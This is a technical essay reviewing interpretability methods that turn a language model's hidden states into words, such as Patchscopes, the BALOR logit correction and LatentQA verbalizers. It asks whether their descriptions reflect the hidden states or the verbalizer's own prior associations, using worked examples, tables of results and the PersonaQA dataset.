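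A check would keep the reading prompt fixed and compare three source prompts: "Here is a purple broccoli", "Here is a green broccoli" and "Here is a broccoli". If the purple version makes the answer "purple" more likely than the other two do, some information about the color reached the answer. Nouns that pass this check and still get the answer "green" would be good examples of the noun's association with green outweighing the context.

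Some items in the gender task could not have worked because the gender comes after the word under study. The source prompt for occupations has the form "This is an exceptional nurse man". In these models, attention moves information only from earlier words to later ones, so the hidden state at "nurse" cannot contain anything about "man". Answering "she" may reflect a stereotype, but it doesn't misreport the hidden state. Occupations make up 19 of the 106 gender items in the full dataset. The other gender prompts put the gender first, but some connect it only loosely to the word under study. When a sentence mentions a male student in a department of nursing, storing "male" at the word "nursing" would be of little use to the model.

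### How much do word counts explain?

Gong and colleagues also investigated where the associations come from. For each noun, they subtracted the less common color's frequency from the usual color's. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to see whether this difference predicts which nouns fall into the biased set.

For Llama3.2-1b, the odds that a noun was biased rose by a factor of 9.3 for each standard deviation increase in the difference (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 19.7). If one noun had a 50% chance of being biased, a noun with a difference one standard deviation higher would have about a 90% chance. The factors for the other three models were between 5.7 and 6.6.

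This effect is weaker than it sounds. The AUC for Llama3.2-1b was only 0.619, where guessing would give 0.5, and the AUC for the other models was between 0.579 and 0.606.

The two results are compatible if the frequencies are very uneven. A few common nouns may have very large differences, which would make the standard deviation large, while most nouns differ from one another by a small fraction of it. Measuring frequency by raw counts, if that is what was done, could contribute to this. A noun that occurs 10,000 times with one color and 9,000 with another would have a difference of 1,000. A rare noun that occurs 90 times with one color and never with any other would have a difference of only 90, although its association is much more one-sided.

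Word counts explain part of the bias, probably a small part. The analysis is correlational, although Gong and colleagues call it causal. It relies on a public imitation of Llama's training text, which may be a worse match for Qwen. It predicts how a model answers when the noun is written out, so it doesn't directly test what happens when a hidden state replaces the noun.

### Did "purple" reach the word "broccoli"?

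The hidden state at "broccoli" contains the color only if attention has moved it there from the word "purple". The model may not need to move it, because when a later question asks about the color, the model can attend directly to "purple", as long as it can identify which object the color belongs to.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism of this kind. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts about two people and two countries, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. In their account, the hidden state at "Alice" contains the name plus a kind of tag, and the one at "France" contains the country plus a matching tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers.

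They tested this by editing the tags. Swapping the two countries' tags reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now connected each person to the other person's country. Also swapping the two people's tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead of tags had almost no effect.

If models handle "a purple broccoli" in the same way, the hidden state at "broccoli" encodes the vegetable and a tag, while the color stays in the hidden state at "purple". The tag is useless in the reading prompt because no word there carries the matching tag. The model could then identify the vegetable as broccoli but would have only its general knowledge to determine the color.

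The broccoli case may not work like this. In the sentences about Alice and Bob, the names come before the countries, so the hidden state at "Alice" could not have contained "France". "Purple" comes before "broccoli", so the hidden state at "broccoli" can include the color. Also, when a text mentions only one object, the model doesn't need tags to keep objects apart.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarizes earlier studies as showing that the last word in a group of connected words collects information about the others. This suggests that "broccoli", the last word of its phrase, picks up the color.

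Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods, and found that a model sometimes holds a pointer to the answer instead of the answer itself. Such a pointer stopped working when they moved it to a text that didn't contain the word it pointed to. Only the two-choice version of the broccoli question contains the word "purple". If "broccoli" held a pointer to its color, the missing word could be one reason why the scores were so much lower without the options. But the researchers found these pointers at the end of a question, and nobody seems to have looked for them at a noun like "broccoli".

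### Pictures drawn from hidden states

Some recent models both process text and generate images, so researchers can see what a hidden state contains without getting a description in words. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) take a hidden state from a text and insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model generates an image. In most of the experiments, they rescale the vector to suit the receiving layer before inserting it.

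The hidden state at a noun can carry information from its context. When the models read "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", the hidden state at "animal" produces a picture of an elephant, although the question never mentions one. Braun and colleagues' test of 20 ambiguous words, such as "bat", also supports this. Each word appeared twice in a sentence with two different meanings. Averaged over two orders of the sentence, the four main models drew the right meaning both times for 12.5 to 15 of the words, compared with about 6 to 8 expected by chance.

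Color was much harder to recover. Braun and colleagues paired objects with two colors or patterns, such as a red and a blue car, and counted a pair as a success only if the pictures showed the right object with the right property in both cases. With the hidden state of the noun alone, the four models together succeeded on 3 of 58 pairs. The researchers then used the request "a photo of a plain thing" and inserted the hidden state of the color or pattern word in place of "plain" and the noun's in place of "thing". When both states came from a simple sentence like "I saw a red car on the street", the models succeeded on all 58 pairs.

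They also tried a text in which the color and the object are further apart: "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it." They combined the hidden states of "red" and "it". On pairs not used to develop the method, this worked for 5 of 8 pairs in the model Show-o2, 3 of 7 in HunyuanImage-3.0, 1 of 7 in SenseNova-U1 and 0 of 7 in BAGEL. Using the hidden state of "it" alone never worked. In Show-o2, replacing the state of "it" with one from a text about a different object changed the object in the picture in 13 of 16 cases.

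These results suggest that models often keep color information in the color word's hidden state without carrying it over to the noun's. They also fit poorly with the idea that learned associations are the main obstacle. Cars come in many colors, so a strong link to one color can't easily explain why the noun's hidden state failed to show red or blue. The low scores on Gong and colleagues' non-biased nouns also suggest that the main obstacle lies elsewhere.

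However, Braun and colleagues warn that a hidden state may contain a concept even when the picture doesn't show it, because the image generator may be unable to use the information in that form. They also studied different models from those in the broccoli experiment, so their results make it more plausible that "purple" never reached "broccoli" but don't establish it.

### Too late to matter

A hidden state may also be needed at a different layer from the one where it picks up the color. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied errors that seem to have this cause. They gave Gemma-2-9B short texts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." followed by "Is it a geographical feature?" In another set, the text said that Egypt's capital had just been renamed from Cairo to Beirut, so the model had to set aside a learned fact, as it must with purple broccoli.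 They made the task harder by adding up to five unrelated sentences.

In their explanation, two processes run in parallel as the text passes through the layers. The model adds the clue about fishing to its representation of "bank", and it adds information from "bank" to its representations of the words in the question. If the information from "bank" is added before the clue has reached "bank", the model answers from the word's usual meaning. A transformer can't go back and correct this, because its early layers have no access to the results of later ones.

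Several results support this account. The logit lens showed no difference between correct and incorrect answers until the middle layers, and the final answer was recognizable by around layer 20 of 42. Stopping other words from attending to the clue lowered accuracy only when the researchers did it in roughly the first half of the layers. They also used a reading prompt similar to SelfIE's to get descriptions of "bank" from every second layer. The unrelated sentences made the right meaning appear in later layers. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the right meaning was less likely to appear at any layer.

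The most direct evidence comes from patching. Lepori and colleagues took the hidden state of "bank" from a later layer and put it back into the same text at an earlier one. This made the model more accurate on all three of their datasets, even when they prevented the intermediate layers from processing the state further. So the improvement came from having the right state available earlier, not from extra computation. The method counts a case as correct if any combination of layers works, which makes success easier, but random changes to the hidden state, also with many attempts per case, helped far less.

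This kind of delay is unlikely in the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli", where the color is right next to the noun and there are no unrelated sentences. The models in Lepori and colleagues' experiments answered almost perfectly without such sentences.

The problem more likely lies in the reading prompt. The model has to move information from the placeholder into the words "green or purple?", and by analogy with Gemma, it may do this mostly in the first half of its layers. Gong and colleagues inserted each hidden state at the layer it came from, which was layer 21 of 32 in Llama3-8b and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4b. By then, the later words of the reading prompt had already passed through about two thirds of the model while the placeholder still held only a meaningless "x".

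Gong and colleagues were aware of this risk. They cite Lepori and colleagues, and their method for choosing a layer partly measures whether changes to the inserted state still affect the answer. But that measure made up only 20% of the score, and the logit-lens comparison made up the rest. Extracting and inserting the state at the same layer forces a compromise, since an early layer may not contain the color yet and a late one may leave too few layers to use it. Inserting a late layer's state at an early layer, as SelfIE does, would avoid this, but the early layers might not be able to process it.

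But late insertion can't be the whole explanation. If the model had picked up nothing from the hidden state, it would mostly have answered by position and scored about 50%. Llama3-8b scored far lower, so it was probably picking up "broccoli" but not "purple". Late insertion could still matter if an object's identity is easier to pick up in the remaining layers than its color.

### Strong evidence, wrong color

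Gong and colleagues prefer the explanation that the hidden state contains the color but the learned association outweighs it. Research on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, shows that learned associations can outweigh evidence even when it is easily available. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made line drawings of objects and filled in between 0% and 100% of each with either its usual color, as in a red apple, or an unusual one, as in a blue strawberry. They also used shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual color.

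When asked what color the object in an image was, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a color in 15% to 25% of cases where the image was a colorless drawing of a familiar object. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did any of the 173 people who took the same test. None of the five models named a color for an empty shape, so the errors depended on recognizing the object.

The models also had to state what share of an object's pixels must be red before one should call it red. They often broke their own rules. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a strong usual color. In one example, it set the threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white, and answered "red".

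GPT-5-mini's estimates of the amount of color were close to the truth when Nemitz and colleagues asked for them separately, so it was not simply misjudging the color. The drawings of objects had denser outlines than the shapes, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the models still followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their usual color than for shapes. People followed their rules about 2 points more often for the objects, a difference that could have been due to chance.

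The models also broke their rules by calling a mostly white strawberry blue when it had some blue on it. A pull toward the usual color can't explain this, because strawberries are usually red. Perhaps the models have learned that strawberries are rarely white, so they answer with any other color in the picture.

The uncolored drawings are the closest parallel to the broccoli experiment, and they show that a model can give an object's usual color despite clear evidence against it. But the models usually got these drawings right, whereas Llama3-8b missed the color from the source prompt in more than three quarters of its answers. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, the higher failure rate is what one would expect if a single hidden state provides much weaker evidence of an object's color than a whole image does.

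### Where does the "green" come from?

This discussion has so far assumed that "green" comes from the verbalizer, but it could also come from the subject model. As that model processes the word "broccoli", its MLP steps may add the usual color even if the text gives a different one. The hidden state would then contain "green", possibly alongside "purple". The Show Rate would count the description "green" as unfaithful because it is false of the text, even though it is true of the hidden state.

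Since the verbalizer in the broccoli experiment was a copy of the subject model, we can't tell from the answer alone which of the two supplied the color. Trained verbalizers have this problem too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbalizer that starts from the same base model as the model under study, and acknowledges that it does not separate their contributions.

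A probe that tests for both colors at each noun could help identify the source of the error. If it detected "green" in the hidden state as often after "a purple broccoli" as after "a green broccoli", the error would probably come from the subject model. Another option is to use a verbalizer with different associations, such as one trained on texts in which broccoli is usually purple. If it output "purple" whatever color the source prompt gave, the answers would be coming from the verbalizer. If it still output "green", the color would have to come from the hidden state.

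## Can the pull of the usual answer be subtracted?

If a model answers "green" because it associates broccoli with green, one could measure how strongly it prefers "green" when given only the word "broccoli" and subtract that preference from its answer about the hidden state. Gong and colleagues proposed this correction, which they call BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration). In nearly all of their tests, it raised the Show Rate, the share of answers that match the source prompt. But the right answer in those tests was always the one the model would otherwise be unlikely to give, and the subtraction can favor that answer even when the hidden state doesn't contain it.

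### The calculation

BALOR runs the model twice. One run uses the reading prompt "The color of x is green or purple?" with the hidden state inserted at "x". The other run asks the same question with the noun written out and nothing inserted: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" Both runs produce a score for every word the model could say next, and BALOR combines them:

new score = (1 + α) · inserted score − α · plain score

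The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the answer as it was. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state inserted | 4 | 3 |
| Plain noun | 5 | 1 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 2 · 4 − 5 = 3 | 2 · 3 − 1 = 5 |

With the hidden state inserted, "green" still leads, but by one point instead of four. BALOR treats this shift as evidence from the hidden state and enlarges it until "purple" wins.

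A model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The logarithm of the odds of one word against another is therefore just the difference between their scores. If d stands for the score of "purple" minus the score of "green", the formula becomes

d(BALOR) = d(inserted) + α · [d(inserted) − d(plain)]

In the example this gives −1 + 1 · (−1 + 4) = 2. If we count only the two colors, the probability of "purple" rises from 27% to 88%. Any α above 1/3 would have changed the answer.

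Gong and colleagues prove that the preference for "purple" grows steadily with α whenever the bracket is positive. The proof is sound, but the condition is weak, because the bracket is positive whenever the model prefers "green" less strongly with the hidden state than with the written word. That can happen even if the hidden state doesn't encode "purple".

### Choosing a layer and finishing the answer

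Trying every pair of layers for extraction and insertion would take too long, so Gong and colleagues use the same layer for both and choose it with two measures:

- Logit difference. This is the logit-lens comparison described earlier: the score of the source prompt's color minus that of the usual color.
- Gradient alignment. They insert the hidden state and compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the right color. They then take the cosine between this direction and a probe's direction for the color, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 1 means that the directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

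They rescale the logit difference and the gradient alignment to run from 0 to 1, then pick the layer where 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second is highest. This gave layer 13 of 32 for Llama2-7b, layer 11 of 16 for Llama3.2-1b, and later layers for the other two models.

The gradient measure is meant to rule out layers where the model has already settled on an answer, but a layer where the hidden state hardly affects the answer can still score high because a cosine ignores length. Gong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures and concluded that they complement each other, though the correlation would also be near zero if either measure were mostly noise. The exact weight matters little, since all the weights they tried led to only two or three different layers per model.

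Answers can be several words long, so BALOR repeats the calculation for each word. In the shared mode, both runs continue from the word BALOR selected. In the divided mode, the plain run continues from the word it produced itself, so one run may have produced "The color is" while the other has produced "Broccoli is usually". The difference between their scores then partly reflects the different wording. The modes are identical for the first word, because neither run has produced anything yet. Gong and colleagues found the shared mode more stable and recommend it.

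### The results

The table shows the Show Rate without correction and with BALOR in the shared mode. The rows marked "with examples" use reading prompts that give other nouns as examples instead of listing the two options.

| Task | Llama2-7b | Llama3.2-1b | Llama3-8b | Qwen3-4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 37.05 → 49.39 | 39.10 → 71.66 | 23.40 → 56.42 | 48.20 → 73.45 |
| Gender | 24.06 → 46.42 | 3.33 → 59.94 | 0.00 → 54.39 | 34.78 → 76.09 |
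| Culture | 36.84 → 54.39 | 35.87 → 57.61 | 9.68 → 39.52 | 45.69 → 74.14 |
| Age | 50.00 → 69.51 | 50.00 → 50.00 | 67.24 → 70.69 | 56.67 → 78.05 |
| Color, with examples | 5.42 → 52.10 | 14.24 → 69.77 | 10.97 → 47.62 | 18.41 → 68.90 |
| Gender, with examples | 34.91 → 37.74 | 6.67 → 26.67 | 12.20 → 29.27 | 26.08 → 41.30 |
| Culture, with examples | 10.53 → 55.26 | 0.00 → 40.65 | 14.52 → 37.09 | 8.62 → 62.07 |
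| Age, with examples | 56.10 → 80.48 | 0.00 → 63.89 | 17.24 → 89.65 | 39.02 → 86.58 |

The advertised 33-point gain, for Llama3-8b on color, is a relative increase of 141%. Several other gains are larger in points, such as the same model's 72-point gain on age with examples.

Gong and colleagues compare BALOR with six baselines: Patchscopes without correction, three cautionary prompts, fine-tuning, and a steering method. BALOR's shared mode beats all six in 29 of 32 cases. It loses twice on gender with examples, both times to the prompt telling the model to "use only internal evidence from the input". That prompt scores 82.08% against BALOR's 37.74% on Llama2-7b, and leads by about 5 points on Llama3-8b. On age without examples, Llama3.2-1b stays at exactly 50% in the shared mode, as if it always picked the first option, but reaches 91.67% in the divided mode.

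Some of the wins are tiny. Llama2-7b's 49.39% on color is 0.30 points above the best prompt, a difference of one answer out of 332, and always picking the first option would score about the same. Llama3.2-1b's gender scores nearly all move in steps of 3.33 points, so that test seems to have only 30 answers. Patchscopes scores can also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues reran it on Llama 3 with jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, its average score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Gong and colleagues report no margins of error for these comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little.

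The choice of strength α may also have contributed to the gains. Gong and colleagues tried values from 0.4 to 4.0 on the biased color nouns and report best gains of 12 to 33 points, depending on the model. The color gains in the table match that range, running from 12.34 to 33.02 points. Gong and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen the best α for each model using the same nouns on which they report the results.

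### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

The other corrections were weak competitors, mostly because none of them was designed for reading hidden states.

The three prompts tell the model not to use outside knowledge, to use only internal evidence, or to answer strictly from the given data. Their effects are inconsistent. The third raised Llama3.2-1b's score on color from 39.10% to 62.94% but lowered Qwen3-4b's on gender from 34.78% to 2.17%. The only "given data" is a vector in place of an "x", and it isn't clear that a model would connect the instruction with that vector.

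Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two texts. They trained on 1,507 pairs of sentences about social stereotypes, a subject largely unrelated to the colors of vegetables. Llama3-8b's score on color rose from 23.40% to 43.48%, while Llama3.2-1b's fell from 39.10% to 21.80%.

The steering method has a similar problem. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) computed a vector that points from biased to unbiased answers and added it to a model's hidden states whenever a classifier detected bias. It used 110 pairs of answers to questions such as whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting, where the unbiased answer is "Not enough information". On such questions, its intended task, it raised Llama2-13B's accuracy from 48.60% to 74.02%. But pushing a model toward "not enough information" doesn't help it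 say "purple", and FairSteer did no better than uncorrected Patchscopes on the gender task without examples in any of the four models.

### What happens to a green broccoli?

In every test of BALOR, the source prompt gave the noun its less usual attribute, and the model preferred the usual one. A rule that ignored the hidden state and always chose the less usual option would have scored 100%. One could apply this rule using only the plain run, by picking the color with the lower score. The prompts with examples nearly demonstrate the rule, since every example gives a noun its less usual attribute.

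To find out whether BALOR reads the hidden state or follows something like this rule, one would have to test it on prompts where the usual answer is right. Suppose the source prompt is "Here is a green broccoli". A hidden state may identify the vegetable less clearly than the written word does, so inserting it could weaken the preference for "green" even though nothing in the text suggests another color. If the inserted scores are 4 for "green" and 2 for "purple", and the plain scores are still 5 and 1, the two colors tie at 3 when α = 1. At α = 2, "green" gets 3 · 4 − 2 · 5 = 2 and "purple" gets 3 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 4, so BALOR would wrongly report that the broccoli is purple.

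The problem is worse when the hidden state conveys nothing. The model then has no reason to prefer either color, so suppose both inserted scores are 3. At α = 1, "green" gets 1 and "purple" gets 5. This four-point lead is twice the lead in the first example, where the hidden state did carry some evidence for "purple".

Gong and colleagues report no test with the usual color in the source prompt, and they didn't run BALOR on the non-biased nouns. So the results can't show how much of the gain comes from color information in the hidden states and how much comes from the inserted states evoking the noun less strongly than the written word does.

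BALOR scores between 49% and 73% on color in the shared mode, so it doesn't just pick the less usual color every time, which would score 100%. But this is only weak evidence that it reads the color. At a high α, its score would also fall below 100% if some hidden states evoked "green" as strongly as the written noun does, or if the model answered with a color that wasn't one of the options.

The 19 occupation prompts in the gender task are an accidental control, because the hidden state can't encode the gender. If BALOR got many of them right, it would be producing the expected answer without that information. Gong and colleagues don't report a separate score for these prompts.

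### The same subtraction with written context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test in *Trusting Your Evidence*, which introduced context-aware decoding, a very similar method for ordinary text. It uses the same formula as Gong and colleagues' method, though they don't cite it. The model runs once with a document and a question, and once with only the question. For example, the document may list Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, when the model would otherwise give only two of them. On questions where the answer in the document had been replaced with a different name, LLaMA-30B gave that name 9.6% of the time without the correction and 37.7% with α = 1.

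Shi and colleagues also tested the correction on unaltered documents, where it raised accuracy for six of eight models. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) later reported a less favorable result in *AdaCAD*. They asked Llama-3-70B 500 questions and edited the documents to contain the model's own answers, so that the document and the model always agreed, as in the green broccoli example. The correction lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0%. On altered documents that contradicted the model, it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%.

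*Two Views, Two Strengths*, by Lee, Park and Lim (2026), explains why. The subtraction favors words that are unlikely without the document, so it doesn't favor an answer the model would already give without it. Averaged over six models, context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on documents that contradicted the model's own answer and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones, where it made 7.1% of the previously right answers wrong. At twice the strength, the loss grew to 7.7 points. Tao and Agrawal (2026) give an example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. The model can answer without the text that Michael Gambon took over as Dumbledore, and the text confirms it. With the subtraction, the model answers "Richard Harris", the actor Gambon replaced.

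BALOR is probably more vulnerable to this than context-aware decoding, where both runs contain the question in words and one has extra text. In BALOR, the run with the hidden state lacks the written noun, so the difference between the two runs reflects both the context and how well a vector can replace a word.

### Would the repairs carry over?

Wang and colleagues adjust α for each word according to how much the two runs differ, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1. Accuracy was then 86.4% when the document agreed with the model and 62.8% when it didn't, so the change avoided most of the damage in the first case but lost much of the benefit in the second.

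For hidden states, this could backfire. With the made-up scores above, counting only the two colors, α would be about 0.11 for the purple broccoli, which is too small to change the answer from "green". For the hidden state that conveys nothing, α would be about 0.26, and the answer would become "purple". The two runs disagree most when the inserted state fails to convey even the noun.

Tao and Agrawal instead let the model answer without the document when the two runs roughly agree and the run without it is confident. Otherwise the model mostly uses the document, and the subtraction is used for only 1% to 2% of tokens. Someone who wants a correct answer may not care which run it comes from. But for a hidden state, the run without context only reflects what the model has learned about broccoli in general, so its answer doesn't describe the hidden state.

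Lee and colleagues' approach seems more promising. They argue that the two runs should differ in only one respect. Removing a document also changes the instruction that refers to it, so they replace the document with an unrelated one. Subtracting only the run with the unrelated document, an earlier method they tested for comparison, lost just 0.3 points on ordinary documents and still gained 5.8 on contradictory ones. Their own method also subtracts a run with the opposite instruction, and it gained on both kinds of document.

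The equivalent for BALOR would be to subtract a run with a different hidden state inserted, taken from "Here is a broccoli". Both runs would then contain a vector instead of a word. Suppose this neutral state gives "green" a score of 4 and "purple" a score of 2, the same as the state from the green broccoli. For any α, the subtraction then leaves the green broccoli's scores unchanged. For the purple broccoli, whose scores were 4 and 3, α = 2 gives "green" 4 and "purple" 5. The correction would now distinguish the two cases, if the hidden states differ as assumed here. Gong and colleagues didn't try this.

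### What BALOR has to know in advance

BALOR requires knowing which word to write in the plain run. That is easy for the hidden state at "broccoli", but many of the more interesting hidden states are at words like "is", where the model has gathered information from a whole sentence. Writing "is" in place of the "x" would not reveal which learned associations to subtract.

A researcher also has to know which attribute to ask about, and choosing the layer requires knowing both the usual answer and the right one for a set of nouns. The researcher could choose the layer and α on known cases and apply them to unknown ones, but Gong and colleagues' tests don't show how well this works. If the known cases all have unusual answers, the settings may favor unusual answers in general.

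*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes a different approach, Concept Lens, which scores candidate phrases without using how likely the model was to generate them. The model generates the candidates from the source prompt and from single-word clues in the hidden state, then reads each one in a fixed text that goes on to mention the capital of France. Concept Lens builds a vector for each candidate from the hidden states in the sentence about the capital and checks how closely the vector's direction matches that of the original hidden state.

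They tested five models on 2,400 sentences that hint at a concept without naming it, such as "black hole" in a sentence about the event horizon. When they made sure the right concept was among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at at least one of the layers they examined in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the figure was 23.1% to 61.9%. The same scoring could be used to compare "purple broccoli" with "green broccoli", but this would again need a control with a green broccoli in the source prompt.

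## Is the verbalizer reading the hidden state or answering from the text and its own knowledge?

A wrong answer like "green" shows that something other than the source prompt influenced the description. The same influence can go unnoticed when it produces a right answer. The verbalizer may have read that answer from the hidden state, or it may have recovered only the subject of the text and added the rest from memory. Li and colleagues tried to find out which of these explains the published scores of Patchscopes and LatentQA.

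### Answering without the hidden states

The first test compared the verbalizer with a text-only baseline on six sets of factual questions that earlier work on both methods had used. The questions cover facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. For example, the source prompt might be the text fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", with "The official currency of x" as the reading prompt. The verbalizer gets hidden states from the fragment. The baseline is the same language model without any training as a verbalizer, and it gets the fragment as text.

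Every method had 20 tokens in which to produce the answer. The average scores over the six sets were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Patchscopes came last even though an answer counted as correct if it appeared for any insertion layer. With Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer did significantly better than the baseline on two sets, both about athletes. For example, it named the right sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline. The hidden states may have helped there, but the verbalizer may also have benefited from LatentQA training, which teaches a model to answer briefly. The baseline sometimes used up its 20 tokens before it got to the answer.

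These results show that the six sets can't be used to detect privileged information, but the verbalizers may still have read some. Because the verbalizer was a copy of the subject model, it could recover only "New Zealand" from the hidden state, supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, and score about the same as if it had read "dollar" directly.

One could try to separate reading the hidden state from answering with prior knowledge by using a verbalizer from a different model family, which has different knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, but it got none of the currencies right and scored no more than 20% on any set. They caution that their training may have been inadequate, so we can conclude little from this failure about what the hidden states contained.

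### Rebuilding the text

A verbalizer can answer from the text only if the hidden states contain enough of it. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the source prompt from hidden states after layer 15, a procedure called inversion. They trained these models on 8.8 million passages unrelated to the test questions.

With the hidden states of all tokens, the reconstruction was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's hidden state, the best score was 13, but the reconstruction often kept the subject and structure of the original. For instance, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

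An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer, when the text was reconstructed from all the hidden states, and about 30% when it was reconstructed from only one. The 30% is lower than Patchscopes scored with its many attempts, but about three times what Patchscopes scored when limited to a single pair of layers.

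When both methods used only layer 15, the LatentQA verbalizer correctly named the athlete's sport in 83% of cases, compared with 76% for inversion, and the athlete's position in 68%, compared with 58%. These results contradict Li and colleagues' statement that inversion always won under that condition. Reconstructed text can therefore account for most of the verbalizer's score on those sets, but perhaps not all of it.

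Inversion can reconstruct a text almost perfectly from its hidden states, so a verbalizer given the hidden states of a whole text effectively has access to the text. This doesn't show that the verbalizer answers by recovering the text, but it could, so a convincing test needs questions that can't be answered from the text.

### Facts that only the subject model has learned

To test this, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person, then trained the subject model on these texts, which the verbalizer never saw. The source prompt is just "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reading prompt asks for one of the attributes.

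There are three versions of the dataset. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, which makes him a skier from France. The third, called Fantasy, uses made-up words throughout, as in the case of Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, whose favorite sport is zephyrball. The average scores over the six attributes for Llama were:

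| | Plausible | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |

The text-only baseline, which had no information about these people, got 36% of the countries right in the plausible version, because a name is a good clue to a country. Scores fell sharply in the shuffled version, which removed such clues. Patchscopes still got 12% right there, mostly on sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and it had 32 attempts. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama 32 attempts at the same questions, it did nearly as well without any hidden states.

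The subject model had learned the facts. When the researchers asked it directly about the Fantasy people, it was right 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

An even more direct comparison keeps the verbalizer and the questions the same and changes only the subject model. The LatentQA verbalizer's answers matched the shuffled facts 4% of the time, whether the subject model had learned those facts or the plausible ones. For Patchscopes, the match rate was 12% when the subject model had learned the shuffled facts and 11% when it had learned the plausible ones. So teaching the subject model the shuffled facts made practically no difference to how often either method reported them.

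The verbalizer's answers depended on the names instead. Given hidden states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the LatentQA verbalizer named the country from the plausible version 94% of the time. For example, the subject model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer would typically have called him Pakistani. This looks like the broccoli problem and leaves the same question open. Processing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't particularly require a model to retrieve anyone's nationality or favorite food. The subject model may store the facts in its weights and bring them into its hidden states only when a question requires them.

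The zeros on the Fantasy version are hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that has never seen the word "Veloria" might be unable to produce it even if the hidden state clearly encoded the country. The shuffled version is the better test because it uses ordinary words.

In one of Li and colleagues' additional experiments, the verbalizer did get some information from the hidden states. The source prompt listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is", so a subject model that had learned the shuffled facts could complete it. The verbalizer had learned only the plausible facts. It never produced the full correct name, but given hidden states from the last layers, it produced part of it in up to 14% of cases, compared with none when the subject model had also learned only the plausible facts.

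Li and colleagues point out that inserting a late hidden state at the same layer of a closely related model mostly lets that model finish the subject model's prediction. That seems right, but part of the name still came from the hidden state. The verbalizer had to supply the rest from its own knowledge and got it wrong.

### How much was there to read?

Li and colleagues used a probe to check whether the hidden states contained the attributes. They made a larger Fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the subject model learned about all 200. They trained the probe on 160 people and tested it on the other 40. The probe was right 25% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 38% depending on the attribute.

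If ten answers are equally common, guessing is right 10% of the time, so the hidden states probably contained something. But with 40 people, 18% means seven correct answers, and guessing would give about four. The probe also had only 160 training examples for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and it was given only the last token at one layer. The facts may have been absent from the hidden states or present in a form that this probe couldn't find. The verbalizers' low scores are therefore only weak evidence that they misread the hidden states.

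In the same experiment, the researchers taught the verbalizer about the first 160 people before training it on LatentQA. It then averaged 24% on the other 40, about the same as the probe. Li and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may need to share the subject model's knowledge to describe it. But this verbalizer had learned the vocabulary, such as the names of the invented countries and foods, and nothing about those 40 people. The scores are too low to tell whether it needed those words to express what it read or just became better at guessing.

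The last experiment reversed the setup by using a verbalizer trained on facts about the Fantasy people and, as the subject model, an ordinary Llama that was not. An accurate description of the Llama's hidden states could not have included these people's favorite foods, so the score should have been close to zero. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Lucky guesses can explain some of these correct answers, especially for Patchscopes, but the LatentQA verbalizer got 45% of the favorite foods right. It almost certainly recovered the name from the hidden state and supplied the food from its own training.

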